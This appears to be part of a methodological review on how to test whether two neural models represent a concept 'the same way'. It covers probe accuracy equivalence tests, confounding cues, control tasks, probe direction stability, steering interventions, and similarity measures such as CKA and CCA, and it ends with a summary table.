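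Meanwhile, the model came to depend much more on the neurons that respond to these elements. For each element, Wilam zeroed the 5% of neurons that responded most strongly and measured how much worse the model predicted tokens that the grammar determines. The median extra loss, compared with zeroing equally many random neurons, was 0.06 nats at the first of the three trained checkpoints, 0.25 at the second and 0.40 at the third. A researcher who had only the probe scores would have called the first and last checkpoints matched. The medians come from only 16 elements and have wide intervals, and the study covers one code model.

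Near 100%, a small difference in accuracy can also correspond to a large difference in how far apart the classes are. Under the Gaussian formula given earlier, accuracies of 98% and 99.9% correspond to class means 4.1 and 6.2 standard deviations apart, while 85% and 87% correspond to 2.1 and 2.3.

The two models should be compared on a harder test, one where both probes score well below 100%. Finding one may take some effort. Wilam also tested whether probes could distinguish two grammatical roles of the same word, such as "for" in a loop and "for" in a list comprehension, and the accuracies were again near 100%.

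### Testing for a match

Once neither probe's accuracy is near the maximum, we can test whether the two accuracies are equal. Both probes classify the same statements, so the comparison should be paired. McNemar's test uses only the statements that exactly one probe gets right. If the probes are equally accurate, each of these statements is equally likely to favour either probe.

Suppose the probe on model A makes 18 errors on 1,000 statements and the probe on model B makes none. All 18 statements favour B, and the chance of a split this one-sided in either direction is

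p = 2 × (1/2)¹⁸ ≈ 0.000008.

Now suppose the researcher had only 200 statements, and one model's probe made 4 errors while the other's made none. The gap in accuracy is slightly larger, at 2 points instead of 1.8, but the smaller sample alone raises the p-value to 2 × (1/2)⁴ = 0.125. Many researchers would report no significant difference and treat the accuracies as matched.

An equivalence test avoids this by making a difference the default assumption. It works as follows:

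1. Before seeing the results, state a margin: the largest difference in accuracy that would still count as a match.
2. Test whether the data rule out a true difference at least that large in A's favour, and then do the same for B. Each is a one-sided test at the 5% level.
3. Call the accuracies equivalent only if both tests succeed. This happens when the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely inside the margin.

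If one probe makes 4 errors on 200 statements and the other makes none, the confidence interval for the difference in accuracy extends to about 4.5 percentage points, so the data can't establish a match within 3 points. If one makes 18 errors on 1,000 statements and the other makes none, the interval runs from about 1.2 to 2.7 points. The difference is then statistically significant but still small enough for the probes to match within 3 points. A researcher who chose a 1-point margin would reject the match.

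The number of statements needed depends on how often the probes disagree. If they are truly equally accurate, an equivalence test with margin δ has an 80% chance of succeeding when the number of statements is about

n = 8.6 q/δ²,

where q is the share of statements that only one probe gets right. Near the ceiling q might be 2%, and a 1-point margin then takes about 1,700 statements. On harder statements q might be 10%, which raises the number to about 8,600, or 950 with a 3-point margin. Shukla's study, which probably used about 400 statements, would have been too small for most of these comparisons.

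Both tests treat the two fitted probes as fixed. Retraining the probes on different samples shows how much the difference depends on the training statements. Passing the tests then supports the claim that a linear probe recovers the label about equally well from both models.

### Cues that go with the label

Two accurate probes may respond to something other than the concept. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, probed Qwen3-14B for three kinds of reasoning. They used 250 questions of each kind, taking the deductive ones from LogiQA 2.0, the inductive ones from ARC-Challenge, and the abductive ones, which ask for the best explanation of some observations, from αNLI. A linear probe at layer 32 of 40 identified the kind of reasoning with 100% accuracy.

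But each kind of reasoning came from its own dataset, with its own vocabulary and layout. For instance, the αNLI questions offer two answers, while the others offer four. A probe that only recognises the dataset would also score 100%.

To remove the effect of format, Sahoo and colleagues used regression to predict each hidden state from its dataset, the number of answer options and the length of the response. They subtracted the prediction and trained a new probe on what remained. Its accuracy was about 33.5%, close to the 33.3% expected by chance. They conclude that format explains the entire separation.

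That conclusion is too strong. Each dataset here contains only one kind of reasoning, so subtracting everything the dataset predicts makes the three classes' average hidden states almost equal. A linear probe can then barely separate the classes, even if the model represents kinds of reasoning. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that the procedure may remove genuine signal, and they leave a milder version, which omits the dataset as a predictor, to future work. The study still shows that probes on such data can't distinguish reasoning from format, which is reason enough to distrust the 100% accuracy.

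A better design breaks the link between cue and label, for example by writing all three kinds of question in one format. If a link is unavoidable, researchers can score the probes separately on the items where cue and label disagree. Suppose plausibility matches truth in 950 of 1,000 statements. A probe that tracks only plausibility scores 95%, and a probe that tracks truth may score the same. On the other 50 statements, the first scores 0% and the second about 95%.

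Another check is how well a classifier does from the text alone. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026), a single-author preprint, compared probes on Qwen3-1.7B with classifiers that used only features of the question, such as its words, its length and any year it mentions. The probe detected with 98.2% accuracy whether a question was about events after the model's training cutoff. The text classifiers reached 95.2%, because nearly every such question names a year.

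The hidden state added more for some other properties and hardly anything for others. The probe beat the best text classifier by 7.4 points at predicting whether the model would refuse a question or answer it wrongly. Its advantage was 2.4 points at predicting whether the answer would be correct, which is within the variation between test folds. Two models with matched probe accuracy on a property like correctness may have little in common beyond having received the same question.

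### Control tasks

Probes can also succeed by memorising words. Hewitt and Liang's control tasks (2019) measure how easily a probe can do this. For a probe that predicts parts of speech, the control task gives each word a random tag that stays the same wherever the word occurs. The tags have no linguistic meaning, so a probe can learn them only by memorising which word has which tag.

For a truth probe, we could build a control task by giving each city a random label, using it for every statement about that city, and testing on further statements about the same cities. Suppose probes on two models both score 95% on truth, but score 55% and 85% on the control task. Their selectivities, truth accuracy minus control accuracy, are 40 and 10 points. The second probe can easily memorise cities, so memorised facts about particular cities may account for more of its 95%. Testing the truth probes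 on cities that don't appear in the training statements would show how much of their accuracy depends on such facts.

Shuffling the labels statement by statement is a weaker check on memorisation than a control task. With shuffled labels, even a probe that memorises every training statement scores only about 50% on held-out statements, whereas in a control task what the probe memorises also helps it on the test items.

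A control task doesn't detect cues that carry over to new items. The probe for kinds of reasoning would probably have high selectivity, since recognising the dataset doesn't help predict random tags. Researchers therefore need both a control task and a test that separates the likely cues from the label.

### Accurate probes with unstable directions

Rodrigues and Kang (2026) show in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* that a probe can be accurate without having a reproducible direction, even though researchers often treat a probe's weights as the direction in which a model encodes a concept. They studied a network with 27 million parameters, which is not a language model. It solves puzzles such as mazes and Sudokus by repeatedly updating a high-level and a low-level internal state.

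In one experiment, linear probes were trained for properties of maze cells, using five random seeds that also changed which mazes were in the training set. For five properties, including whether a cell is a dead end or a junction, probes on the high-level state were 77.8% to 84.9% accurate. But the average cosine between directions for the same property from different seeds was 0.02 to 0.19, where 1 means the same direction and random directions give about 0.035 in absolute value. Probes for walls and open cells, which were 100% accurate, had cosines of 0.79 and 0.76.

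If two probes on the same network can point in nearly unrelated directions, a difference in direction between two models may mean very little. Before comparing models, we need to know how much a probe's direction varies when only the training sample changes.

Probes with very different directions can also make nearly the same predictions. Suppose hidden states have two coordinates, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.01, and two probes have the weights (1, 10) and (1, −10). The probes point in almost opposite directions, with a cosine of −0.98. But because the second coordinate hardly varies, the correlation between their scores is +0.98.

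Mahalanobis cosine similarity corrects for this. For two probes with weights u and v, it is

uᵀΣv / √(uᵀΣu · vᵀΣv),

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the hidden states on the data of interest. Since uᵀΣv is the covariance between the probes' scores, the whole expression is the correlation between them.

Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, tested whether this measure predicts how well a probe works on a new dataset. They compared each probe with a reference probe trained on the new dataset, using 24 datasets about truthfulness, gender and general language tasks in two Llama models and one Qwen model. A linear fit on the Mahalanobis cosine explained more than 93% of the variance in AUC in every condition, while a fit on the ordinary cosine explained as little as 6%.

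They also derive the relationship for two balanced classes whose scores are Gaussian. Let s be the distance between the class means along the probe's direction, in standard deviations. If the best possible probe separates the classes widely, then

AUC = Φ(s/√2) and Mahalanobis cosine ≈ s/√(4 + s²).

The two values are 0.76 and 0.45 at s = 1, 0.92 and 0.71 at s = 2, and 0.98 and 0.83 at s = 3. Both level off as s grows, so one is almost a linear function of the other. The linear fit is worse when the classes are unbalanced or when the reference probe uses the difference between class means. In the second case, it explains 79% of the variance. The method also needs labelled data from the new dataset.

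Rodrigues and Kang report only ordinary cosines, so their unstable probes may agree in their predictions more than their directions suggest.

The Mahalanobis cosine requires both probes to be in the same space, so using it on two models would need a fitted map between their spaces. We can get the equivalent information more simply by running both models on the same statements and correlating the two probes' scores. If each probe separates the classes by four standard deviations, which gives 97.7% accuracy, the scores will have a correlation of 0.8 even when the models share nothing but the label. Calculating the correlation separately for true and false statements lowers this baseline to zero. A high correlation then shows that the probes also rank the statements within each class similarly, although a shared cue such as plausibility could cause that.

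### Does the match hold on other data?

Kazei also tested whether probes work beyond the dataset they were trained on. Before a model began its reply, the probes predicted whether its answer to a factual question would be correct. The models were Llama 3.2 3B, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3-1.7B, and the questions came from PopQA, TriviaQA and ConfabQA, a dataset Kazei designed for the study. Kazei trained a probe on each dataset, tested it unchanged on the other two, and compared its margins, meaning how far its accuracy exceeded that of always guessing the more common outcome.

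In Llama, the probes beat guessing by an average of 18.9 points on the training dataset and 15.2 points on the others, so they kept 81% of their margin. The corresponding figures were −54% in Gemma and −14% in Qwen, where the probes did worse than guessing on average on the other datasets. The Qwen figure is weak evidence, because its probes barely beat guessing on the training dataset.

This result shows that a probe's success on one dataset is a poor guide to how well it generalizes, as Cho and colleagues' transfer tests within single models also suggested. It isn't an example of matched accuracies diverging on new data, because the three models weren't matched on accuracy.

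Part of the drop could come from the probe's threshold. Suppose half of the answers are correct in the training data but only a fifth in the test data, so always guessing "wrong" scores 80%. A probe that gets 77% of each class right would then score 3 points below that baseline, even though its AUC could be about 0.86. Reporting AUC as well would distinguish a badly placed threshold from a direction that no longer separates correct answers from wrong ones.

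Kazei suggests that Llama's result comes from a stage of post-training that teaches the model to refuse questions it tends to get wrong, but the models also differ in many other ways. Size alone is unlikely to explain Llama's stronger probes, because probes on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model beat text classifiers on PopQA by about as much as probes on the smaller Qwen did.

Researchers should train both models' probes on the same statements and test them on the same sets of new statements, such as statements on other topics, negated statements and other question formats. The models pass this check if the probes succeed and fail on the same sets, within the stated margin. Passing supports a claim about the concept over the range tested.

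### Information that a model doesn't use

A probe can recover information that has no effect on the output. For example, if the next layer's weight matrices map some direction to zero, changes along that direction don't affect that layer, but a probe may still detect them. Most transformers also add each layer's output to the existing hidden state, so a probe may pick up information from an earlier layer long after the last layer that uses it.

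An intervention tests whether a model uses the information a probe detects by changing the hidden state and observing the output. Rodrigues and Kang removed each probe's direction from the puzzle solver's states by replacing a state z with z − (z·w)w, where w is the probe's direction scaled to length 1. In Sudoku, probes could tell with about 88% accuracy whether a digit broke a rule. Removing their directions had little effect, about the same as removing random directions. By contrast, setting the whole high-level state to zero at every step lowered the share of correct cells by 19.3 points.

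The Maze results include a close parallel to two models with matched accuracy. Probe accuracy for whether the network's current solution connected start and goal was 94.5% from the high-level state and 92.3% from the low-level one. But the two states had different roles. When Rodrigues and Kang replaced the low-level state with one from a different maze, the share of valid paths fell by 43 to 56 points at every step they tried. Replacing the high-level state had little effect until the last step, where the share fell by 26 points.

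A model may still use a property even if removing one probe's direction doesn't change the model's output. If several directions carry the property, as the unstable Maze probes suggest, removing one leaves the others in place. Researchers should therefore keep training new probes and removing their directions until no probe can recover the property, and only then judge the effect on the output.

Adding a direction to a model's hidden state tests whether that direction is enough to change behaviour. Kazei took 30 questions that Qwen3-1.7B answered wrongly and shifted the hidden state at the end of each question along the refusal direction by about 0.9 times the state's typical length. The share of replies that opened like a refusal rose from 10% to 97%, but only 30% were actual refusals. Shifting the state along the direction that predicts correct answers had no comparable effect.

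In the same model, Kazei trained a second refusal probe on hidden states taken just before the final normalisation. It separated refusals from wrong answers as well as the first probe did, but pushing along its direction had about half the effect. Other refusal directions, 50° to 81° apart, produced similar numbers of refusals. So we can't infer how strongly a direction affects behaviour from its probe's accuracy or its similarity to another direction.

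The push applied to each model's hidden states should be the same fraction of their typical length, because lengths vary greatly between models. Its effect should be compared with that of equally large pushes in random directions. In Gemma, a push of about 0.3 times the typical length along the refusal direction turned 30% of wrong answers into refusals, compared with 3% to 7% for random directions. A similar push in Qwen turned 13% into refusals. Both models therefore respond to their refusal direction. Gemma may respond more strongly, but with 30 questions per model, the difference could be chance.

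A pass shows that the information can change the chosen behaviour in both models. It doesn't show that both compute or use the information by the same mechanism. A steering direction that transfers from one model to another doesn't show this either, as the previous section explained.

### Agreement over many concepts

All the tests so far concern one concept. Scores such as CKA instead compare whole sets of hidden states. Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024) show in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* that these scores also measure how well linear decoders agree, averaged over many possible tasks.

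Let the rows of X and Y be two models' hidden states for the same n statements, with the averages subtracted. A decoding task is a list z of target values, one per statement. The decoder for X uses the weights w that maximise

zᵀXw/n − ½wᵀGw,

where the matrix G determines how strongly different weights are penalised. The solution is w = G⁻¹Xᵀz/n, so the decoder's predictions are K_X z, with K_X = XG⁻¹Xᵀ/n. The predictions from Y are K_Y z in the same way. Multiplying the two sets of predictions item by item and adding up gives zᵀK_X K_Y z, which is large when they agree.

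Averaging over random tasks whose target values are uncorrelated and have variance 1 gives the trace of K_X K_Y. If G penalises all weights equally, rescaling this trace so that identical models score 1 gives linear CKA. If G is the covariance matrix of the hidden states, the result is the average squared correlation from canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which finds the pairs of directions in the two models that correlate most strongly.

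The two scores can disagree because their decoders treat high-variance nuisance directions differently. The decoder behind CCA corrects for these directions. When all weights have the same penalty and true and false statements are equally common, the other decoder's weights are proportional to the difference between the class means, so it doesn't make this correction.

The earlier Gaussian example shows the effect. Model B's hidden states were model A's with ten nuisance coordinates stretched by a factor of 100, and the best probe scores 97.7% on both. The stretch is an invertible linear map, so the CCA score is 1. But with plenty of data, linear CKA is about 0.02, because the stretched coordinates account for almost all the variance in B and very little in A.

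Neither score is strong evidence about any single concept. With 400 statements, the possible tasks span 399 dimensions, and truth is one direction among them. Two models could disagree on truth despite a high CKA, or agree on it despite a low one. Harvey and colleagues also derive the agreement on the worst possible task, which can be low even when the average is high. They suggest fixing z when a researcher has a particular hypothesis. If z is the truth label, their rescaled measure is the correlation between the two decoders' scores, as discussed above for probes.

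Rigid alignment is a stricter test than decoder agreement. If two models align closely under rotation, their linear decoders provably agree closely on average, but decoders can agree without a close alignment.

### Equal similarity scores with different neurons

Even two models with very high similarity scores may organise information differently across their neurons. Suppose one neuron in a model responds to truth and another to topic. Rotating the plane of their activations by 45° gives two neurons that both respond to a mixture of truth and topic. All distances between statements stay the same, so CKA, rigid alignment, neighbour overlap and k* can't detect the change.

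Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, produced such a difference by training small image networks to recognise handwritten digits and giving some of them an additional objective that pushed individual neurons to specialise in one digit. Accuracy stayed at about 98.5%. Over 20 random seeds, CKA with the ordinary networks was 0.976 in both groups.

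They described each neuron by its responses to all images and measured how similarly the neurons were arranged in the two networks. This encoding similarity was 0.958 for the ordinary networks and 0.502 for the specialised ones. The networks' behaviour also differed somewhat, with the ordinary ones averaging 31.8% accuracy on strongly blurred images and the specialised ones 28.2%.

The evidence comes from a workshop paper on a very small network, and the difference in behaviour is modest. Bertram and colleagues found that similarity measures were also insensitive to which subset of neurons they chose from mouse brain recordings and larger vision models. Nearest-neighbour accuracy was an exception, falling from 0.80 to 0.20 in one set of visual cortex recordings while measures such as CKA stayed high. Neighbour statistics can therefore reveal some differences that global scores miss, but they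 cannot detect a pure rotation.

Individual neurons matter if a researcher wants to know whether two models compute a concept with the same components, but the researcher can ignore them if the goal is to monitor the concept with a probe.

### Which test supports which claim

The table lists the tests by claim. All of them require the researcher to decide in advance how to choose layers, and k* also needs the checks for twins, hubs and dominant coordinates described earlier.

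| Sense of "the same way" | Test | Baseline | What a pass permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| The label is equally decodable | Equivalence test on held-out accuracy, away from the ceiling | Control task and a classifier that sees only the text | "A linear probe recovers this label about equally well from both models, on this dataset." |
| Both probes respond to the concept | Items where likely cues and the label disagree, and new datasets | Accuracy of a classifier that uses only the cue | "The match holds over these kinds of data and doesn't depend on these cues." |
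| The probes rank examples alike | Correlation of the two probes' scores within each class | Shuffled pairing of statements within each class | "The probes agree on more than the label." |
| The hidden states agree up to a linear map | Variance that a map explains on new statements, in both directions | Shuffled pairing, and a map between models that share only the label | "A linear map accounts for this share of the variance, on this kind of text." |
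| The hidden states agree up to rotation and scale | Error of a rigid alignment on new statements | Shuffled pairing, calibrated for width and number of layers | "Relative distances are similar to this degree." |
| The examples have the same neighbours | Neighbour overlap | Shuffled pairing within topics | "The models share this proportion of neighbours, at this k and layer." |
| The classes have the same local geometry | Equivalence tests on purity and on the mean, spread and skew of k* | Labels swapped within true–false pairs, or shuffled if there are no pairs | "The classes are mixed to a similar degree, though possibly with different neighbours." |
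| Both models use the information | Removing and adding the direction in each model, at the same relative strength | Random directions of equal size | "This information affects this behaviour in both models." |
| The neurons are organised alike | Encoding similarity | Networks trained the same way from different random seeds | "The models' neurons have a similar range of response patterns." |
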